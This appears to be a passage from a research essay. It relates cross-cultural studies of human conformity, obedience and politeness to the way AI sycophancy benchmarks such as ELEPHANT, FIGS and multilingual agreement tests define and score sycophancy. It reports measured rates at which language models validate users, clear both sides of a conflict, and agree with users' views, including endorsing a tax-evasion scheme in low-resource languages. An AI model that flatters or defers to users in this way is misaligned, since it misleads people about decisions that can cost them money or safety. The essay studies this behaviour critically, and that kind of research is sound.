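| Experiment takes place 40 years later | −0.36 |
| All participants are women instead of men | +0.20 |

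Fifty points is slightly more than the gap between the United States (91) and Japan (46). So conformity differs about as much between two very different countries as it does between the 1950s and the 1990s.

The decline over time matters because most researchers outside the US compared their results with Asch's originals. A team that repeated the task in a collectivist country in 1990 might have found the same error rate as Asch and concluded that culture made no difference, even though Americans in 1990 would have conformed less than Asch's students. This assumes that the decline happened elsewhere too, which Bond and Smith doubt. Their evidence for the decline is strongest for the US, and they suggest that Americans may have conformed less because they were becoming more individualist. If so, the first two rows of the table partly describe the same thing.

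The 133 experiments are weaker evidence for a link with collectivism than their number suggests, because 97 took place in the US and only 16 outside Europe and North America. There was only one each from Ghana, Kuwait, Lebanon, Hong Kong, Zaire and Zimbabwe. Some of the largest effects came from outside Europe and North America, including 2.72 standard deviations in Zimbabwe and 3.20 among Indian Fijians. But participants in Brazil, Lebanon and Hong Kong conformed about as much as Asch's students, and students in Zaire conformed no more than those in a comparable American study. The statistical model also fitted poorly. Its predictors, including individualism, explained only about 18% of the variation between experiments.

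Besides values, the way a society gets its food may also explain differences in conformity. In the 1960s, John Berry found more conformity among the Temne, a farming people in Sierra Leone, than among Inuit on Baffin Island. He theorised that farming societies need compliant people and hunting societies need assertive ones. Later studies in Australia, New Guinea and North America gave the theory weaker support.

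Control groups outside the US judged the lines almost perfectly, except in Zaire, where they made errors 15% of the time. In the other countries, greater difficulty in judging the lines evidently does not explain why participants agreed with the group, which makes conformity easier to compare.

### Obedience

Milgram's most famous experiments, from 1961 and 1962, tested obedience. An experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task, and to raise the voltage step by step to 450. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting. Participants who continued to the end counted as fully obedient.

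The psychologist Thomas Blass later compared replications of Milgram's obedience experiment from different countries. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* reports that, on average, 60.94% of participants obeyed fully in the American studies and 65.94% in the foreign ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50*, Blass also reports no link between obedience and the date of the study.

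Those two averages hide large differences between individual countries. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges lists rates of 42% in India, about 50% in Spain, and about 80% in Germany and Austria. If each study had 40 participants, as Milgram's basic conditions did, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between India and Germany. But different teams ran these studies, so differences in procedure could explain some of the gap.

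Collectivism is a poor explanation for the gap, because Hofstede scored India as more collectivist than either Germany or Austria. Obedience also held steady over the decades in which American conformity fell. Deference therefore doesn't seem to be a single national trait that would show up equally in every experiment. Many people in a country might refuse a scientist's orders even if people there rarely contradict their friends.

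We are unlikely to get much better data. The American Psychological Association's 1973 ethical principles for research with human subjects and the National Research Act of 1974 effectively ended experiments this distressing in the US.

### Agreeing to requests

The American psychologist Robert Cialdini lists several principles that make people more likely to say yes. One is social proof, the tendency to do what similar people do. Another is consistency, which *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007) explains as the wish to back up public commitments to avoid seeming erratic or dishonest.

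In *Compliance with a Request in Two Cultures* (1999), Cialdini, Wosinska and colleagues asked university students in Poland and the US whether they would take part in a marketing survey without pay. Before answering, the students considered either how often they had agreed to such requests themselves or how often their peers had. Both kinds of information affected the students' answers in both countries, but their own history had more influence on the Americans and their peers' history had more influence on the Poles.

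The researchers also measured how individualist or collectivist each student was. These personal differences explained most of the gap between the countries, and nationality added relatively little. So a collectivist American may respond to social proof much as a collectivist Pole does. This is more direct evidence about collectivism than Bond and Smith had, because they knew only national scores, not the values of the people who judged the lines. However, the students only said what they would be willing to do. *Reexamining personal, social, and cultural influences on compliance behavior* (Chen, Hui and colleagues, 2006) later extended the comparison to Hong Kong.

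In *Consistency-Based Compliance Across Cultures* (2007), Petrova, Cialdini and Sills asked American and Asian students at a US university to complete an online survey, and later sent them a related request. The Americans were less likely to agree to the first request, but among students who had agreed to it, the Americans were more likely to agree to the second. The students' individualism or collectivism helped explain this difference.

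An earlier "yes" therefore seems to have a stronger effect on American students than on Asian students. But the students decided for themselves whether to agree the first time. If the few Americans who said yes were the ones who really liked surveys, while many Asian students agreed out of politeness, the Americans would have said yes more often the second time even if both groups cared equally about being consistent. Asian students who chose to study in the US may also not be typical of people from their home countries.

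### Advertisements that match the culture

Advertising studies compare different messages to see whether the same one works best everywhere. Han (1990), in *Individualism and collectivism*, found that advertisements in the US appealed to individualist values more than Korean ones did. Han also tested such appeals in an experiment, and published this research with Sharon Shavitt in 1994. Promises of personal benefits persuaded Americans more than Koreans, and promises of benefits to family or other groups persuaded Koreans more. The size of the difference depended on the kind of product. *The influence of culture on advertising effectiveness in China and the USA* reports a similar pattern, with exceptions for some products.

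Koreans and Americans could be equally persuadable on average and still differ on which of two advertisements is more persuasive, so such results don't imply that people in one country are easier to persuade. Similarly, the average effect was the same in the invented countries A and D, but models X and Y ranked differently. An AI model that mostly argues from personal benefit might therefore rank first for persuasiveness in the US and second in Korea.

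In 2009, Hornikx and O'Keefe pooled experiments comparing culturally adapted advertisements with unadapted ones. The adapted advertisements were more persuasive and better liked, especially when the adaptation concerned individualism or collectivism. But the thesis *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* notes that studies within Europe found no such benefit, even though European countries differ in how individualistic they are. In *The potential effect of cultural priming*, Hornikx tried to produce the benefit by first showing Western Europeans images that expressed individualism or collectivism, but again found none.

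*Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023) is a newer meta-analysis covering 25 years of experiments. Its title seems a fair description of the findings. Culture sometimes changes which message works best, but a country's individualism score does not reliably predict when.

### Evidence that samples differ little

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested whether psychology experiments generalise and found little variation between countries. It repeated 28 published experiments, each in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Results depended much more on which effect was being tested than on who the participants were, and they differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures.

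This is good evidence against assuming that every psychological finding varies between countries. Researchers tested every sample with the same protocols, which reviewers had approved in advance, so the comparison avoids the differences in procedure that affect the studies of conformity and obedience.

This finding may not apply directly to deference, because none of the 28 effects came from an Asch or Milgram experiment. Only 15 of the effects replicated at the usual level of statistical significance, and an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary much between countries. The comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures was also exploratory, meaning the team hadn't set it up in advance as a formal test.

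Small differences between countries can also matter when the effects are small. The median effect in *Many Labs 2* was only 0.15 standard deviations, against 0.60 in the original studies. Suppose an effect averages 0.15 across countries, and the national effects have a standard deviation of only 0.10. About 95% of countries would then fall between −0.05 and 0.35, so the effect could more than double in one country and disappear in another. The average would not be a very reliable guide for a regulator who wanted to know the size of an AI's effect in a particular country.

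### Whether Japanese people conform more

Psychologists have compared Japan and the US more than any other pair of countries, usually expecting Japanese people to be more collectivist. Takano and Osaka (1997) reviewed the evidence and found little support for this. Two conformity experiments and five questionnaire studies had found no substantial difference, and in two experiments on cooperation, Japanese students were more individualist than American ones. *An Unsupported Common View*, a second review by Takano and Osaka, found that 14 of 15 studies did not support the usual belief. They argued that the exception had little to do with individualism as people ordinarily understand it.

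Even Hofstede's survey ranked Japan near the middle for individualism, 22nd of 40 countries, with the US first, as Takano notes in *Japanese Collectivism*. Takano says the popular belief in Japanese collectivism owes more to bestselling books, many of which relied on proverbs and anecdotes. The sociologists Ross Mouer and Yoshio Sugimoto showed how easily anecdotes could "prove" the opposite by pointing out that Japan's traditional sports, such as sumo and judo, pit one person against another, while the West's most popular sports are team games.

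In 2008, Takano and Sogon ran an Asch-type task in which Japanese students faced members of groups they belonged to. They were testing the common argument that experiments with strangers miss Japanese conformity because Japanese people conform to their own groups and not to strangers. *Paper Review* (2024), a blog summary of the study, reports that the students conformed 22.5% of the time, compared with 36.8% in Asch's experiments.

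Asch's figure is the wrong benchmark, because Bond and Smith found that strict replications of his later experiments averaged only 25% conformity, and that American conformity had fallen for decades. It is fairer to conclude that these Japanese students conformed about as much as participants elsewhere. However, an earlier Japanese experiment by Williams and Sogon found very strong conformity among peers (3.11 standard deviations in Bond and Smith's data), so it is not entirely settled whether people conform more within in-groups.

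Takano and Osaka updated their case in 2018, and a journal published it with several commentaries. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, called their evidence irrefutable. Vignoles, in *The "common view" and the "cultural binary"*, agreed that support for the belief was strikingly absent, and also criticised the general habit of dividing the world's cultures into two kinds. Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, argued that the conclusion was misguided, that the review's method lacked rigour, and that researchers in the field had long since moved on from the belief it attacked.

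Another objection is that people rate themselves against those around them. A Japanese student who is collectivist by American standards may feel independent compared with classmates, and so give a middling answer on a questionnaire. Takano and Osaka argued that this doesn't change their main conclusions. The objection doesn't apply to the conformity experiments, because participants in them don't rate themselves.

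Low statistical power is a bigger worry for those experiments. Bond and Smith's estimates imply that the 45-point gap between the US and Japan should produce a difference in conformity of about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with 40 people from each country would miss it about seven times in ten. A couple of experiments that find "no difference" are therefore weak evidence that none exists, though they do count against the stereotype that Japanese people are especially conformist.

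Both sides can be right, because conformity might rise with collectivism across many countries but differ little between these two countries. Only five of the 133 experiments Bond and Smith analysed took place in Japan, and they described the earlier Japanese research as inconclusive.

### Country averages and individuals

Bond and Smith's model predicts that average conformity will differ by 0.35 standard deviations between two countries with a 50-point gap in individualism. If conformity is normally distributed with the same spread in both, a randomly chosen person from the more conforming country will conform more than a randomly chosen person from the other only about 60% of the time. An AI assistant designed to be firmer or gentler depending on a user's country would therefore often treat that user wrongly.

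A separate problem is that a correlation across countries may not hold among the people within them. Assuming that it must is called the ecological fallacy. For example, countries with more hospital beds may have longer-lived citizens, even though people in hospital are sicker than people who aren't. Matsumoto points out that Hofstede warned readers against this fallacy in the book that made the individualism scores famous. The scores come from an analysis of national averages, so they describe countries rather than individuals.

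Individualism seems to work differently at the two levels. In Hofstede's analysis, individualism and collectivism are opposite ends of one scale, so a country can't score high on both. Yuki and Takemura (2014) describe a meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier in which North Americans were more individualist than almost anyone else but also very collectivist, on some measures more so than Japanese people.

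Matsumoto's remedy is to measure the supposed cause in each participant and check whether it accounts for the difference between countries. Cialdini and Wosinska did this, which is how they could tell that personal outlook mattered more than nationality. Without such measurements, a researcher could attribute the difference between Poles and Americans to collectivism, but equally to religion, income or recent history.

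### What carries over to an AI adviser

Bond and Smith thought that participants in Asch's line task mostly kept their own view in private and agreed aloud to avoid standing out. A user alone with a chatbot has no group to stand out from, and Asch found very little conformity when the majority was only one or two people. If Bond and Smith are right, national differences in the line task are a poor guide to how people respond to an AI that contradicts them.

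One result doesn't fit this explanation well, though. People who agree only to avoid standing out should conform less when the group can't see their answers, but Bond and Smith found no significant drop in the 14 experiments where answers were hidden. Perhaps 14 were too few to detect it. Or perhaps some participants began to doubt what they saw, and people could doubt themselves in the same way when a confident AI disagrees with them.

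Whether findings on obedience apply to chatbots depends largely on why participants obeyed. Milgram's experimenter was in charge of the laboratory and presumably an expert on the shock machine. A chatbot may seem like an expert, but users don't usually think it has a right to give them orders. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, showed 35 students a film of an obedient participant and asked them to rank six explanations for the behaviour. Expertise came first with an average rank of 2.31, followed by the right to give orders at 2.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

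These were onlookers' guesses, so they don't settle the question. But Milgram, who had long insisted that the experimenter's power came from being in charge, also accepted in 1983 that expertise was present too. An AI adviser would then have at most part of the experimenter's power. Participants with expertise of their own can also challenge an expert. One of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter urged him on by saying that the shocks caused no permanent damage, he replied that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks do.

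The research on requests and advertisements probably applies best to chatbots, because they can deliver the same messages. A chatbot can tell users that most people like them have already agreed, or remind them of what they said earlier. These reminders may work less well coming from a chatbot if people stay consistent to protect their reputation, since users might not care whether a chatbot finds them erratic. Experiments with AI persuaders can test this directly.

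The experiments' reliance on students and their age are further reasons for caution. At least 105 of Bond and Smith's 133 experiments used students. Bond and Smith cite the general belief that students are more individualist than their compatriots, so these samples may understate how much whole populations differ. The median publication year was 1968. Conformity seems to have fallen in the US between the 1950s and the 1990s, so we can't assume that it has stayed the same since.

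All these studies concern people who defer, whereas in sycophancy the AI defers to the person. Still, Bond and Smith noted that their own term, "conformity", suggests weakness because Western cultures value speaking one's mind. Elsewhere, people may consider it tactful to agree in public while disagreeing in private, and tactless to answer independently. People from such a culture might consider a chatbot's reply merely polite when an American rater would label it sycophantic. Linguists' theories of politeness help to examine this possibility.

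## Politeness norms and the definition of sycophancy

The best-known theory of politeness began with a comparison of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. In *Universals in language usage*, reissued in 1987 as the book *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1978) found that speakers of these unrelated languages phrase polite remarks in strikingly similar ways. They argued that this is because people everywhere want to protect face, the public self-image that is at stake whenever they talk to each other.

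Face has two parts. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Telling somebody that their business plan is bad threatens their positive face, and telling them to drop it threatens their negative face. Brown and Levinson give the weight of such a threat as

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture. People state a light threat outright. As the weight rises, they add compliments or friendliness, then hedges and apologies, then resort to hints, and eventually say nothing.

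Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5, and two people have the same low opinion of a plan. If the first is criticising a close friend's plan, D = 1, P = 1 and R = 3, so W = 5, and they might just say it won't work. If the second is a junior employee criticising the boss's plan, D = 3, P = 5 and R = 3, so W = 11, and they might only ask whether anybody has checked the rent.

The theory allows for cultural differences, because people in one country may consider criticism a bigger imposition than people in another. Under the theory, only the two kinds of face and the formula are universal. Critics therefore can't refute it just by showing that Japanese sounds more polite than English.

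### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) argued that Japanese speakers care less about their own territory than about their position in a group and whether its members accept them. Even to say that today is Saturday, a Japanese speaker has to choose a plain, polite or very formal verb, depending on the listener. The remark threatens nobody's face, so the formula gives no reason to soften it.

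Sachiko Ide calls this side of politeness *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". Speakers recognise which form the situation calls for and use it, whatever they want from the conversation. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traces it partly to the Japanese distinction between one's own group and outsiders.

Yueguo Gu objected in 1990 that offers and invitations don't normally threaten negative face in China. A Chinese host who keeps insisting that a guest stay for dinner is being polite, although an English guest might feel pressured. Gu also saw politeness as a norm that society enforces, and thought Brown and Levinson had reduced it to a tool for individuals.

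Haugh (2005) lists more than a dozen studies of languages other than English, and most of these studies consider the concept of negative face biased towards Anglo-American ideas of politeness. But Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, questions whether the Japanese evidence refutes the theory, and objects to sorting languages into those whose speakers choose strategies and those whose speakers obey norms. That objection seems fair. English speakers say "Your Honour" in court because the setting demands it, and a Japanese speaker can choose an extra-respectful verb to flatter someone.

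The dispute matters for sycophancy because a checklist based on negative face covers hedges and vague suggestions. A model writing in Japanese could grovel through its verb forms and titles, which an English checklist doesn't cover. Missing this would be construct bias, and so would treating the honorifics that every shop assistant uses as grovelling.

Studies of how people phrase things don't sort countries neatly into direct and indirect ones. Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper found that German speakers made complaints and requests more directly than English speakers. But when Tomoko Takahashi and Leslie Beebe asked people how a professor would correct a student's mistake, Americans mostly began with something positive and Japanese participants seldom did. A Japanese speaker may well be blunter than an American when the hearer has little power.

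Norms can also change within a generation. In the early 1990s, Rong Chen found that students in the Chinese city of Xi'an rejected nearly all the compliments in a written questionnaire. When Chen and Dafu Yang repeated the study there less than twenty years later, students accepted most of them. These studies all used questionnaires or role play, so participants may behave differently in real conversations.

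### When courtesy misleads

An agreeable sentence deceives people only if they draw a false conclusion from it, and whether they do depends on how others around them use it. Suppose that in two communities half of all business plans are good, and advisers call some plans "very promising".

| | Good plans that advisers call promising | Bad plans that advisers call promising | Chance that a "promising" plan is good |
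|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Community B | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. In A, for example, it is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10). The phrase is informative in A but routine courtesy in B.

Now suppose a chatbot calls every plan very promising. Users in A become 89% confident that a plan is good when only half are, while users in B go from 50% to 51%. A judge who counts compliments would give the chatbot the same score in both places, even though it badly misleads only the users in A. This assumes that people interpret a chatbot as they would a local adviser. If users in B expect machines to be blunt, they might take the compliment literally.

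Criticism raises the same problem. A user is about to sign a lease for a café that needs 400 customers a day, on a street where 150 people walk past. A simple rubric gives a reply one point each for validating the user, hedging its advice, and accepting the user's assumptions.

| Reply | Validates | Hedges | Accepts assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't sign. You need 400 customers a day, and only 150 people walk past." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
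| "You have put great care into this. I wonder if 400 customers might be a little ambitious here. Perhaps the lease could wait." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Brilliant plan. Sign the lease." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first two replies give the same advice in a language where "perhaps the lease could wait" is the normal way to say no. But the rubric gives the second reply the same sycophancy score as the third, which could cost the user their savings. The second reply's score is right in some settings, because someone used to direct advice might miss the warning and sign the lease.

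*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same form of polite or empathetic reply can be harmless in one context and misleading in another, so researchers have to specify where sycophancy begins before they can detect it.

### ELEPHANT and the Reddit standard

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark directly on face theory. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and measure four kinds:

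- validation, or affirming the user's feelings and perspective
- indirectness, or hedging where clear guidance is possible
- framing, or accepting the user's assumptions without question
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each reply as sycophantic or not. A model's score is the share of its replies labelled sycophantic minus the share of human replies labelled sycophantic, so zero means the model's replies get the label as often as human replies do.

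On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models still scored 46 percentage points higher than the human replies, averaged over the three measures.

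The top-voted comment on each of these posts serves as the human reply. One such comment told a man who kept asking a woman out that he looked "desperate and creepy". Many Americans would never say this to a friend. People who post on the forum have asked strangers to judge them, so its standard of candour partly reflects an unusually blunt genre. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it also reflects Western and American norms. *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, says that the forum tends to find people not at fault, although some critics consider its users too harsh.

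A different human standard would shift every model's score by the same amount. This would keep the models in the same order from most to least validating, but it could change which one scores closest to zero, which the benchmark treats as best. On the advice questions, Qwen2.5 validated users in about 51% of replies and Llama-3-8B in about 81%, so Qwen is closer to the human rate of 22%. In a community whose advisers validate people 80% of the time, Llama would be closer, at about one point above the human rate, while Qwen would be about 29 points below it.

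### Taking both sides

Cheng and colleagues designed the moral test to depend less on local norms, arguing that people would side with only one party in a conflict, whatever norms they hold. They took conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, which gave 1,591 pairs. They then asked each model whether the user telling each story was at fault. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs.

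This test works even where a community would reverse Reddit's verdict. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has called her young and stupid. Reddit sided with the daughter. Readers with stricter ideas about what children owe their parents might side with the mother, but they would still blame one of the two. The test is less reliable if a community would blame neither, because clearing both parties would then be a sincere judgement. Each party also tells the story in their own way, so an honest listener could believe both versions.

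The researchers tried a similar test with NormAd, a dataset of etiquette from 75 countries. In each of 858 scenarios, somebody breaks a local norm, and the offender and the offended person each ask the model whether they are right. The table shows how often six of the models sided with both.

| Model | Reddit conflicts | NormAd scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 49% |
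| GPT-4o | 40% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 11% |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.2, so how well a model does on the Reddit conflicts doesn't help predict how well it does on NormAd. Culture is one possible reason, but the questions also differ. The NormAd prompts ask for a yes or no, and some models may simply tend to answer yes.

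In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts saying that the user was from the US, the UK, Germany or China, and the scores barely changed. This could mean that the benchmark is robust or, equally, that the models ignored the user's background. If Germans expect blunter advice than Britons, a model that gives both the same advice is more sycophantic by German standards than by British ones.

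The researchers also checked whether they were just measuring politeness. Among the human replies to the advice questions, GPT-4o's politeness ratings correlated only weakly with validation (0.27), indirectness (0.25) and framing (−0.25). This is decent evidence that the measures differ from politeness in English advice, but because the benchmark is only in English, it is little evidence about languages in which indirectness is a larger part of being polite.

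### Separating substance from manner

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise ELEPHANT for counting warranted warmth as sycophancy. Their own benchmark gives one score for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and another for whether the model accurately acknowledges the user's feelings and choices. A simulated user puts pressure on the model over ten turns, and an automated judge scores the conversation.

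Without special instructions, the eight models tested failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of the relevant scenarios. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to acknowledge the user properly from 5.5% to 41.8%, which a sycophancy score alone would not show.

This approach handles the café example better than the simple rubric does. The indirect reply can score well on warmth, and its compliment doesn't automatically count as sycophancy. However, one rule requires a clear conclusion. It permits politeness but penalises a reply that obscures its main objection. Whether "perhaps the lease could wait" obscures the objection depends on the reader, so the judge still needs to know how people in the user's community talk. People may also differ in how much sympathy they expect from an adviser. Like ELEPHANT, FIGS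 covers only English.

### What experts consider sycophantic

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compares five dictionaries and shows that they define sycophancy as insincere flattery of powerful people for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition because they can't observe a model's intentions. But motive helps distinguish a flatterer from a polite person. Without it, researchers have to separate sycophancy from politeness using only the model's words and their effects.

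Researchers don't agree on where to draw the line between politeness and sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they cover by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Of these papers, 44 covered explicitly giving in on a checkable claim. Only five covered implicitly protecting the user's feelings, and only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities or status.

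Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives the average ratings.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| About the user's position | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| About the user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but implicit deference scored only 0.21. Much polite behaviour, such as a reassuring tone or softened criticism, belongs in the bottom-right cell, which these experts hardly considered sycophantic. Tests that score such behaviour as sycophancy are therefore contentious even in their original language. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) proposes measuring explicit praise separately from the implicit affirmation in social sycophancy tests, which would at least isolate the behaviour more widely accepted as sycophantic.

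Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed a lot about individual behaviours. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For the average of all 106 it was 0.960, which sounds reassuring but follows from the number of experts:

106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.960

Averaging removes individual disagreement but not a bias that most of the group shares. Most of the experts (67.9%) were in the United States, and Ye and colleagues note that non-English-speaking research communities were underrepresented. A hundred experts in Japan or Brazil might produce an equally reliable average with the behaviours in a different order.

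### A universal definition and a local one

One definition of sycophancy is a departure from truth. A dose of medicine that is dangerous in Seoul is also dangerous in Chicago, so a model that approves it to please a doctor is sycophantic in both cities. This definition sets the same standard for every language, but it covers only questions with a correct answer. Ye and colleagues describe an extension by Atwell and others, which compares the model with an ideally rational reasoner who has the same evidence, rather than with the truth. The model is sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's view than that reasoner would.

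The alternative is to define sycophancy by local norms of candour, so that a reply is sycophantic if it is more agreeable than an honest adviser in the user's community would be. This definition supports different tests from the first. It fits the intuition that routine courtesy isn't flattery, and it can cover personal advice, where truth is often hard to establish.

| Test | If the standard is truth | If the standard is local candour |
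|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure, as in SycEval | Intact | Intact wherever people expect advisers to stand firm |
| ELEPHANT: validation and indirectness | Not a test of sycophancy unless the reply misleads | Usable with a local human baseline |
| ELEPHANT: framing | Intact where the assumption is demonstrably false | Usable with a local human baseline |
| ELEPHANT: clearing both parties | Intact as a test of consistency, if the two stories contain the same facts | Intact where people would blame exactly one party |
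| FIGS: following the evidence | Mostly intact, but clarity depends on the reader | Needs a judge who knows the local norms |

Under the local definition, a model can meet the standard even when it goes along with a senior doctor's wrong dose, provided that junior doctors in that hospital never contradict senior ones. It is also unclear which human adviser should set the standard, since people speak differently to friends, students and bosses. Unlike a human adviser, a chatbot can't lose its job for disagreeing, and some users may turn to one precisely because the people around them won't be frank.

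The truth-based definition depends on local knowledge, because a literally true reply can still leave a false impression, and some literally false compliments, like those in community B, don't. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI banned even white lies in the April 2025 version of its published rules for its models, while in the December version it objected to those that amount to sycophancy and go against the user's best interest.

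It seems best to judge a reply by what the user comes to believe, and to let the wording vary. The café owner should learn that the plan will probably fail, whether the adviser says so bluntly or hints at it in a way local readers understand. Checking this requires asking local readers what they think the adviser meant, but ELEPHANT and FIGS score only the text of the conversation.

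## Sycophancy tests of models in many languages

Researchers have started to test models for sycophancy in languages other than English, and their results seem to conflict. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 languages and found that models agreed with users more often in languages for which they had little training data. But *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) found that one of the models it tested gave in to users most often in English, its strongest language.

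Neither team measured social sycophancy, so different norms of politeness probably aren't the main reason their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from how each test scores a model that performs poorly in the language.

### Agreement in 38 languages

In Shah and colleagues' prompts, a user states an opinion and invites the model to agree. One user plans to evade taxes with an offshore shell company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft. The model doesn't write a reply. It only assigns probabilities to two fixed ones, in this case one that calls the scheme strategic and one that calls it fraud. The score of a reply y to a prompt x is

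S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the reply's N tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time. S is the average log-probability per token, which researchers call length-normalised because of the division by N. An item counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher score.

The team prepared 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and translated them by machine. They classed 19 of the languages as high-resource (such as Spanish and Arabic), 14 as low-resource (such as Hindi and Tamil) and five as "zero-shot" (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The zero-shot languages hardly appear in the data used to teach models to follow instructions. The table shows how often each of six open models preferred the agreeing reply.

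| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed most in the zero-shot languages. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did no worse in the low-resource tier, made up mostly of those languages. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training, which is largely in English, does not carry over to languages that are scarce in the models' training data.

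### Agreement by coin flip

A model that can't read Lao has no basis for choosing between two replies in Lao, so it will pick the agreeing one about half the time if nothing else favours either. In high-resource languages, all six models pick the agreeing reply well below 50% of the time, so a poorer understanding of the text would raise that rate even if they had no tendency to defer.

Suppose a model flips a coin on a share q of the items and treats the rest as it would in a high-resource language, where its rate is r. Its overall rate is then

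(1 − q) × r + q × 50%.

For guessing to explain Llama's rise from 24.1% to 35.2%, the share of items it guesses on would have to be q = (35.2 − 24.1) / (50 − 24.1), or about 43%. That is quite plausible for a small model in languages like Khmer and Odia. The same calculation gives 55% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen. Qwen's figure is somewhat less plausible, but possible.

Guessing would also explain why Qwen's rate rose about as much on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones. Between the high-resource and zero-shot tiers, it rose by 19.8 points on safety-critical topics such as illegal activities and by 18.2 points on neutral topics such as diet. Shah and colleagues call this alarming and take it to mean that safety training offers no extra protection where it matters most. But a model that can't tell whether a text is about diets or tax fraud would produce much the same pattern.

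A chatbot that endorses tax fraud is just as bad for a user in Laos whether it does so by guessing or out of deference. But a model that guesses needs training on more Lao, while a deferential one needs training to disagree with users.

Researchers could estimate q by adding items that pair a relevant reply with an off-topic one. A model that picked the relevant reply 60% of the time would be guessing on about 80% of those items.

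### Rates above 50%

In the zero-shot tier, Mistral, Sarvam-M and Aya all agreed more than 50% of the time, which is the rate random answers would give on average. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since each model's zero-shot rate covers 24,750 items. On safety-critical topics, several models agreed more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

The models may be deferring to users, but the overall zero-shot rates are only 5 to 7 points above 50%, and features of the test could also produce that excess.

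One such feature is token length. Models split text in unfamiliar scripts into many small tokens, some of which are easy to predict from the ones before them. These tokens raise a reply's average score without making the whole reply more probable. In the invented example below, the extra tokens are perfectly predictable, so the total log-probabilities stay at −50 and −57.

| | Agreeing reply | Disagreeing reply | Model prefers to |
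|---|---|---|---|
| English | −50 / 25 tokens = −2.00 | −57 / 30 tokens = −1.90 | disagree |
| Both replies four times as long | −50 / 100 = −0.50 | −57 / 120 = −0.48 | disagree |
| Uneven lengthening | −50 / 100 = −0.50 | −57 / 105 = −0.54 | agree |

If both replies grow in the same proportion, the choice stays the same. It changes in the last row because the agreeing reply became 4 times as long and the other 3.5 times as long. Uneven lengthening can therefore distort the results, at least where the two scores are close, but a higher number of tokens alone can't.

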